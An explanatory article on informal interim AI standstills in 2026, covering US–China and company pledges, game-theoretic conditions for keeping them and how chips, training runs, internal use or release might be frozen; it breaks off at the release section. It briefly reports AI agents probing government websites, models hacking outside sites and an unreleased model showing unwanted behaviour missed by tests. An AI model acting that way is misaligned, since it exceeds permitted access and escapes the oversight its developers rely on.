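# Informal interim standstills on AI: how governments and companies agree to hold back compute or deployment, and whether it lasts

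## What an informal standstill is, and where matters stand in December 2026

An informal standstill on artificial intelligence (AI) is an understanding in which two or more governments, companies or a mix of both agree to go no further than a stated point for a time. Each party keeps what it already has. A company that joins a standstill on training can go on selling its existing models, and a country that joins a standstill on chips keeps the chips in its data centres. The understanding is interim if it lasts only until a date, an event or a fuller agreement. It is informal if no treaty, statute or enforceable contract backs it and the parties expect certain conduct of each other without intending a court to enforce it. The promise can be spoken, implied or written.

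The United States and China have a standstill of roughly this kind in trade. In November 2026 China extended for two months its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on American goods and kept charging an additional 10%, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The two governments have nothing comparable for AI, and as of 4 December 2026 they have announced no agreement to limit the training or release of AI models.

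### Standstill, reduction, ban, regulation and pause

A standstill, unlike a reduction, lets the parties keep what they already have. Trade negotiators call a promise to add no new barriers a "standstill" and a promise to remove old ones a "rollback". In AI, a reduction would mean retiring models or dismantling data centres, which is much more demanding than waiting.

A ban prohibits an activity, usually with no end date. A regulation comes from an authority that can punish violations, and it covers everyone in a class whether or not they agreed to it. In 2026 the US government applied export controls (legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad) to the Mythos and Fable models of the AI company Anthropic. The controls took the models off the market for weeks, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This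 was not a standstill, because Anthropic was complying with a government order.

One company's own pause is harder to distinguish from a standstill, because the press uses the same words for both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He wrote that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on security by January falls short, and its smaller research projects will continue in the meantime and make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause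 and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A standstill requires at least two parties, and Anthropic is the only party to this delay. Amodei gave the company's own standards as the reason, and it can end or extend the delay without consulting anyone. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. That may be right, but it is a guess, and it gives a rival very little to rely on.

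OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, has made pauses of the same kind. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after its agents (AI systems that act on computers on their own) probed US government websites. OpenAI made the restart depend on its own confidence in additional safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did in the meantime.

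### The technical terms

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs a model. People measure it in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A training run is the process that produces or changes a model, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, comes later. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or by releasing it to customers (public deployment). A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

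Anthropic's measures show why these distinctions matter. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of one frontier model. Anthropic also limits internal deployment by waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company has also paused some launches, which limits public deployment. A headline that reads "Anthropic pauses" could refer to any of these measures, so a rival asked to match the pause would need to know which one was meant.

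### Who promises, and how much of it is on paper

There are three kinds of informal standstill, depending on who the parties are. When both are governments, there is no higher authority to enforce the promise. The most important pair for AI is the United States and China. In September they agreed to open a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which commits them to exchange information but sets no limits.

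In an agreement between a government and a company, the two sides are unequal because the government can often turn a request into an order. One example is OpenAI's agreement with the US government to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. It comes closer to a true standstill than anything else American officials and companies arranged in 2026, because it held back a particular model at another party's request.

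In a standstill between companies, the parties are rivals, and a company that waits alone loses customers. The closest they have come to a mutual promise so far is on outside scrutiny. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who check the company's conduct and have the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI then promised the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both commitments but judges that the access is less employee-like than the companies promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

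Any of these pairings can leave a fuller or a thinner record. There are four degrees:

- Spoken only. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, by the account that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave in a television interview.
- Parallel statements, in which each party announces what it will do and there is no common text. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises about evaluators in this way.
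- An agreed but unsigned text. Leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, ordinarily adopt their summit declarations by consensus and do not sign them.
- A signed text that is not legally binding. Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.

A readout is one party's own published summary of a meeting, so it may not record what both sides promised. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting, for example, differ in scope. Bessent's version, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerns military decisions. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should together "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The accounts do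 not contradict each other, but they describe different promises, and Xinhua's wording is closer to a proposal by Xi than to a settled agreement.

Even a signed agreement can depend on an official readout for its details. After US officials met the Accord's signers on 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and, in the White House's words, "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

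### Where matters stand on 4 December 2026

The table lists the main promises and holds of 2026 that bear on AI restraint.

| Date (2026) | Who promised what to whom | Written record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September | OpenAI agreed with the US government to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 | The government kept its framework for releases secret | Center for American Progress |
| After July | OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training after their models hacked outside sites; neither promised this to another party | Company disclosures | Center for American Progress |
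| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, told the public that they would admit embedded evaluators | Separate statements | thezvi |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards; no counterpart | Company report | Associated Press |
| 24 September | The US and China promised each other a dialogue and an incident channel | Separate readouts | CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) |
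| 29 September | Six companies promised the White House internal controls and outside audit | Signed, voluntary text | CNA |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in military AI decisions, by the US account | Bessent's interview; a different Chinese readout | Rediff |
| 30 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; no counterpart | Chief executive's essay | Amodei |
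| 3 December | Signers of the Accord agreed dates with the White House for audits and controls | White House statement | CNA |

The best-documented promises have not stopped any work. The Accord has signatures and now a timetable, but it covers audits and internal controls and leaves the companies free to train and release what they like. The pauses did stop training, but the companies had no obligation to anyone to make them. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception, though the public has not seen the text of any agreement.

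Eleven weeks after Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted on 2 December. That may change. Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

The strongest calls for restraint come from inside the companies. Ya Libnan reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. More than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a milder letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", without specifying how. Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to block training or releases, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build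 its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, which he presents as a small first step.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each further threshold. Of the calls made that day, this one is closest in form to a standstill because it includes both limits and a condition for passing them, but it is still only a proposal and has not yet restrained anyone.

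Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. He cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which warned that capabilities could outpace human oversight but said the institute remained "highly uncertain". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists his four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. A developer could follow all four without ever stopping at a particular point, so the compact as proposed is closer to regulation than to a standstill.

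The clearest refusals to slow AI down come from Washington. In September, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts with Burnham's appeal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small firms cannot.

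Bessent's refusal rests instead on a prediction about China. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress says Chinese cooperation could in principle change the calculation, but concedes that it might change nothing. Beijing has set its own conditions. Early in September, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV asked that any talks separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first show that its rules are equally effective against American companies.

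Amodei is partly a refuser himself. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. thezvi complains that Amodei has never said whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The complaint is fair. A standstill that held on all sides would remove much of the worry about authoritarian rivals, but it would not affect the other two reasons, and someone who accepts those may decline a standstill even when the rival is willing.

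The two presidents could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. It would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that by July the United States had already cut down the summit's agenda and sources were describing Miami chiefly as a backdrop for that meeting. IBTimes UK expects the AI Security Institute to publish draft international technical standards for discussion before the leaders gather.

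Burnham's compact is further off. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies among the obstacles. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for it before acting, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Until then, any restraint between countries will probably have to rely on less formal arrangements.

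## Deciding whether a standstill can hold without enforcement

A party to a promise that no court will enforce still has a reason to keep it if it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. A party that cheats gets ahead until the other side notices and resumes its own work, which puts both back in the race they wanted to avoid. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how large the gain is, how long it lasts and how much the party cares about what happens afterward.

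Game theorists study this choice with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies and reported a growing belief among developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. If the players play only once, both cheat. In a standstill, the parties choose again every month, and each can respond to what the other did.

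### The condition for keeping the promise

Suppose two parties each choose in every period whether to hold or race. A party gets T if it races while the other holds, R if both hold, P if both race, and S if it holds while the other races, with T > R > P > S. To each party, a payoff next period is worth δ times the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. When the payoffs are money, Hamilton College's *Game Theory* gives δ = 1/(1+r), where r is the interest rate.

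Both parties follow a rule that Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes: hold as long as everyone has held, and after a single breach race for ever. Let k be the detection lag, the number of periods before the other side sees a breach and responds. A party that always holds gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) today. A party that cheats gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth

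[T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Holding is at least as good if R ≥ T − δ^k (T − P), or

**δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The table shows the lowest δ at which a party does better by holding, in that case and in two variations.

| Payoffs | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Cheating pays more: T = 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
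| Racing hurts more: P = −3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

δ reflects both a party's impatience and the chance that the relationship ends before the penalty arrives. If a period is a month, a δ of 0.89 corresponds to an interest rate of about 12% a month, and few governments are that impatient. But if a perfectly patient party's rival needs six months to detect a breach, and the party sees an 11% chance each month that someone wins the race outright or a new government discards the arrangement, its δ is down to 0.89, the lowest value at which the standstill can hold.

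A known end date causes a different problem. Both parties cheat in the last period because no one can punish them afterwards. Since both will cheat then anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives this as the standard result for any fixed number of rounds. An interim standstill with a fixed expiry date has this weakness unless the parties expect to renew it or have other dealings they don't want to spoil.

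The formula also understates the patience needed if parties would respond to a violation with anything milder than racing forever, which is the harshest response available within the game. In practice a party may want a milder response anyway, because under the grim rule one false alarm ends the standstill for good.

### Unequal leads, more parties and a final prize

The example gives both parties the same payoffs, but in AI one side is ahead. A standstill keeps the other side in second place, so that side probably gains less from holding back. The condition therefore has to be worked out separately for each party, and the standstill lasts only as long as the party more tempted to break it is willing to hold back.

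A standstill is harder to sustain with more parties. Each needs its own reason to comply, and if the others respond to one party's cheating by racing, they also hurt everyone who kept the promise. A strong developer outside the arrangement makes complying less attractive to everyone inside it. This is why the AI employees' July letter asked for a way to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's idea of a pause has the same requirement. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, which in practice means laboratories in both the United States and China.

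A decisive final prize changes the game more, because the winner may never face another round. Abraham and colleagues study a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at the baseline wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

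Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers the baseline as long as it expects the other to stay there. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so any c above 2 makes it a coordination game. An informal understanding could work well in that case, since each side needs only confidence in the other, not the threat of punishment. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate.

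Abraham and colleagues then model the race over many rounds, with a probability p that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. When p is close to 1, the threat of a permanent race can sustain cooperation as long as the ordinary returns from mutual restraint exceed those from mutual racing. As p falls, the final prize matters more. So a standstill is easier to keep while AGI seems far off, although demand for one is likely to be strongest when AGI seems near.

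### Gan's model: the time to respond runs out

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this problem in months. Gan models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader.

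Diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader, closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap between them each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and eventually has only its own slower research. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speed, the time to catch up is ln(1+u)/d, where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice the original lead. A leader with a six-month lead would then have about 12 months, which Gan calls the response window, in which it could discover that the follower was secretly advancing and restart.

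The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6 (defined above). Gan builds them from an assumed value for survival, a larger value for strategic control, development costs, and a chance of catastrophe that is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

Monitoring replaces the fixed detection lag. Inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of m per month, so the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time gets the racing payoff, P, and an uncaught one gets T. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as in the repeated game, which is about 32% with these payoffs.

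That threshold is low and could mislead a negotiator. At that level, a rational rival is indifferent between cheating and holding, but a rival that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 for each unit of monitoring, so neither will accept more than about 0.056 findings a month. Even at that maximum, a secret advance at the start of the pause would go undiscovered for the full 12 months about half the time.

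The window then shrinks because compute doubles every six months during the pause, even though nobody is supposed to use it for stronger models. A follower that cheats later starts with more compute and catches up faster, in 8.6 months if it starts cheating after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. A shorter window requires more monitoring. At month 18.9, the window falls below 6.89 months, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than cooperation is worth.

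| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equals, and 12 months of secret full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
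| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring mark the point where the game stops applying, rather than a breakdown. By then, less time remains before the scheduled restart than the follower needs to catch up, so a secret advance could no longer succeed before the pause ended. Matched safety research also helps, by making the pause safer. This raises the value of holding, so a shorter window is enough.

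Compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the date most among the physical and strategic inputs that Gan varies one at a time. The cost of monitoring is an illustrative figure, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan also sets the leader's own window, if the leader is the one that cheats, at 12 months by assumption. Gan further assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months while the follower races still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, so the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating if all that matters is who reaches that level first.

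So the dates are not a sound basis for planning. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it depends only on chips continuing to accumulate while the work stops. It also suggests that a standstill on training would last longer if it slowed the growth of compute.

In the model, an informal standstill with no monitoring fails on the first day because cheating is worth 3.2 and holding is worth 2.5. Ordinary intelligence work and leaks by employees might provide some of the 32% chance of discovery without formal inspection, but Gan does not estimate how much. Renewing the standstill repeatedly, which Gan leaves out, could also help because each side would have more to lose.

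### The case for seeking one

Those who think a standstill can hold without enforcement start from the danger that countries share. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or rogue AI agents would cause turmoil around the world whichever country was responsible, so each government has a selfish reason to stop the other from being reckless. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably worries most about an American lab rushing out a model under pressure from investors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow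 the AI race* (2026).

In the formula, shared danger lowers P and makes holding easier, but only for a party that believes in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is small is still in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival is not. Extreme danger also weakens the threat to restart the race, which helps keep a standstill together. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with those of the underlying scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that catches the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety work, and cooperation is then supportable only until month 10.4.

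The second argument is that safety work needs time. Choussat and Khoja would use the time to make models harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and to correct training methods that can encourage models to go rogue. Legislatures could also write considered rules instead of emergency ones. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%.

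These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the most advanced level. If the follower's programme instead continues to completion, the risk is 79% after a 24-month pause, compared with 99% when racing at full speed. A pause therefore helps much more if the follower's safety work also improves. A leader pausing alone for 12 months reduces the risk to 29%, almost as low as a mutual pause of the same length. The other side's promise helps mostly by letting the leader safely wait longer.

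Supporters also say that a standstill can rest on self-interest and doesn't need trust. The Center for American Progress says that both sides only have to grasp how severe the risk is. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make verification a key part of their proposed halt, which the United States and China would lead, because the two countries don't trust each other.

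But self-interest also gives each party a reason to cheat when nobody is looking, so this argument depends on how good the monitoring is. Monitoring can also be a threat. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's secrets. Gan's monitoring cost excludes that harm. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI laboratories already leak so much, through staff turnover and espionage, that foreign inspectors would learn little more. That may be true of commercial research, but it is harder to believe of military projects.

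### The case against

The most common objection in Washington is that the United States would lose its lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium was impossible without giving up the competitive edge over China, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei shares some of this worry.

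The objection is strongest against a pause by one country alone. If both countries stop, the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's baseline, a country that stops alone has 12 months before its rival catches up. But a follower that is six months behind and has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying China's *Global Times*, cites Stanford's AI Index for a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Test scores don't measure that gap in months, and they are weak evidence of who has more chips. Still, if the countries are that close, a standstill between them would require much faster detection of violations than Gan's baseline does.

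Another objection is that the rival will cheat, openly or in secret. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives a historical example of each. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, the others had already shaped their navies around the treaty's limits. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that both problems are worse for AI, because it has nothing as easy to count as naval tonnage and because permitted research looks the same as forbidden research.

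Choussat and Khoja propose putting inspectors inside the laboratories to read the logs and question staff. A short informal standstill avoids part of the naval problem, because a few months of waiting change an industry much less than a decade of treaty limits on shipbuilding changes a fleet, but it does not address the Soviet problem. R Street favours dialogue and voluntary norms, and warns against letting them gradually become binding limits.

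In a repeated game, a standstill can hold without anyone forcing a violator to comply. The injured party only has to resume its own work soon enough to matter, and prefer doing so to waiting. In Gan's baseline it does prefer this, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6. The Internet Governance Project (2026) overlooks this mechanism when it argues that even perfect detection would be useless because nobody can force a large and powerful state to comply.

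A third group of critics thinks a slowdown would serve those already ahead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Sputnik, says of the companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The critics also point out that Amodei pairs his call for pacing with tighter controls on chip exports to China. Some in the West suspect a commercial motive because Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele calls the warnings a sales pitch, according to The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*.

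The usual reply is that a promoter's motives don't matter if the promoter stops too. That answers the charge of salesmanship well enough, because anyone can check whether a proposal restrains the companies that want it. It works less well for China, because a standstill does leave the leader in front. In Gan's model, that lead shortens the time a standstill can last. If the leader expects to get 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month in which the standstill can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60%, it falls to 2.9.

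Export controls make a pause safer for the leader to offer, because they slow the follower's research and give the leader more time to respond. But Beijing sees the same controls as containment, which makes the offer less attractive. An American government that wants both the controls and a pause would probably have to give China something in return.

### A test for a proposed standstill

Rough answers to these questions are enough to rule out many proposals.

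1. What would each party get by cheating alone, by holding together and by racing? Work out (T − R)/(T − P) for each party separately. If the result is close to 1 for either of them, the promise is unlikely to survive any delay in detection.
2. How many months would the other side need to notice a breach and restart its own work? If a cheat could win a decisive lead in less time than that, the standstill offers no protection.
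3. Would the injured party really restart? If it would rather go on waiting, because racing is too dangerous or too expensive, the rival has little to fear.
4. What do the parties still want from each other after the end date? If the answer is nothing, expect cheating towards the end.
5. Who could race from outside, and how long can the parties tolerate it?
6. How much more computing power will each party have halfway through? Ask the second question again with that figure.

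## Defining what stops: chips, training runs, internal use or release

Nobody can recognise a breach until the parties have agreed what has to stop. An AI standstill can freeze the stock of chips, the size of training runs, a company's internal use of its new models, or the public release of models. If only one of these is frozen, a developer is still largely free to continue the other three, so how much the parties give up depends on which one they choose.

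### The stock of chips

Under a freeze on chips, each party stops adding to its computing power. This slows next year's work more than this month's. The freeze is expensive because it limits how many customers a company can serve. However, it limits the growth in compute that shortens a standstill in Gan's model, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain.

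If a standstill covers only new chips, the parties can still use the chips they have for anything, including training. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. By another estimate in the same article, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference (running finished models for users). A company could therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips if it served fewer customers or ran fewer experiments. Josh You thought it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips for three months in this way, but a company with no other way to get ahead might see it differently.

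A party can also rent chips from a firm outside the standstill, hide some, or replace old chips with faster ones if the limit is a number of units. Scher and colleagues address the last problem by counting "H100-equivalents", which measure each chip against a widely used Nvidia model. Their draft agreement forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They also want governments to track down existing chips, because the danger depends on the total number that are unmonitored. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. An informal standstill will often have little besides voluntary declarations, which is a good reason not to base one on chip limits alone.

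### The size of training runs

A limit on training delays stronger models but lets the parties sell and study the ones they have and go on building data centres. The size of a run is the product of four numbers:

**FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. Take 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP a second, at 40% utilisation, for 30 days (about 2.59 million seconds):

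10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

On the same assumptions, a training run of 10^27 FLOP over three months needs about 320,000 chips, which is consistent with You's estimate of at least 200,000 and probably more. Someone who knows how many chips a rival has, or how much power they draw, can also use the same calculation to estimate how soon the rival could reach a given compute threshold.

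If the parties forbid any run above 10^26 FLOP, a developer with these 100,000 chips can still train for 25 days, using 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows three ways to get a stronger model despite the limit.

| What the developer does | FLOP in each run after the start date | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trains for 25 days, then begins a "new" run from the finished weights for another 25 | 8.6 × 10^25, twice | 1.7 × 10^26 |
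| Adds reinforcement learning to an older model that took 9 × 10^25 to train | 5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Trains for 25 days with algorithms a year better | 8.6 × 10^25 | The equivalent of 2.6 × 10^26 with the old algorithms |

The parties can close the first two gaps by counting all the computing that went into a model's weights, whenever and wherever it took place. They would still have to settle details, such as whether to count the computing used in reinforcement learning for the model's many attempts at each task.

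The parties to a standstill also need a rule for large models that produce training data for smaller ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a 2024 claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had used its unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei later denied that a larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders could not check which account was true, and they would have the same problem during a standstill unless the developer opened its records.

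Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability steady at that rate, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10^26 to about 5.8 × 10^25 after six months. They could schedule such reductions in advance, but progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which would take nearly two years at the usual rate. The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. That seems excessive for a six-week standstill, during which the trend would improve efficiency by about 14%.

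A limit on pretraining compute alone would have missed at least one important model, OpenAI's GPT-5. If the industry had agreed in early 2025 to pretrain nothing larger than GPT-4.5, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5, because Epoch estimates that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor. The publication Transformer attributes the decrease partly to a chip shortage and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance.

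Scher and colleagues set their limits far below 10^26 FLOP. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Their main reason is that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also note that some models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, took only slightly more than 10^24 to train. By the time an agreement took effect, better algorithms and data would make a model trained within the limit more capable than it would be now. They want to stop before a dangerous model exists because, after that, the parties would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks.

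These limits depend on monitoring. At the speed and utilisation used above, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24, so their owner could do little harm unobserved. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 in seven hours. A company could break the ban overnight on machines it normally uses to serve customers, and without inspectors probably nobody would notice. For an informal standstill with no inspection, a limit near the largest run so far is probably better. It allows more progress, but a breach would take weeks and occupy a large part of a company's chips, so the other side would have some chance of noticing.

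### Internal use

A freeze on internal use lets a company finish training a new model but not use it in its own work. It is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A freeze would remove only the new model's extra help, because older models would keep writing code.

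Such a freeze is easy to get round because a company can describe research as testing or safety work. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company, objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. The line is often unclear, since a better way to find faults in training code helps with both kinds of work.

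But removing the exemption would make some unwanted behaviour harder to find. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods, after seeing unwanted behaviour that its standard tests had missed. It saw the behaviour because staff were using the model under close monitoring. A complete ban on internal use would have prevented this discovery, so the parties would do better to allow a small number of named uses.

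### Public release

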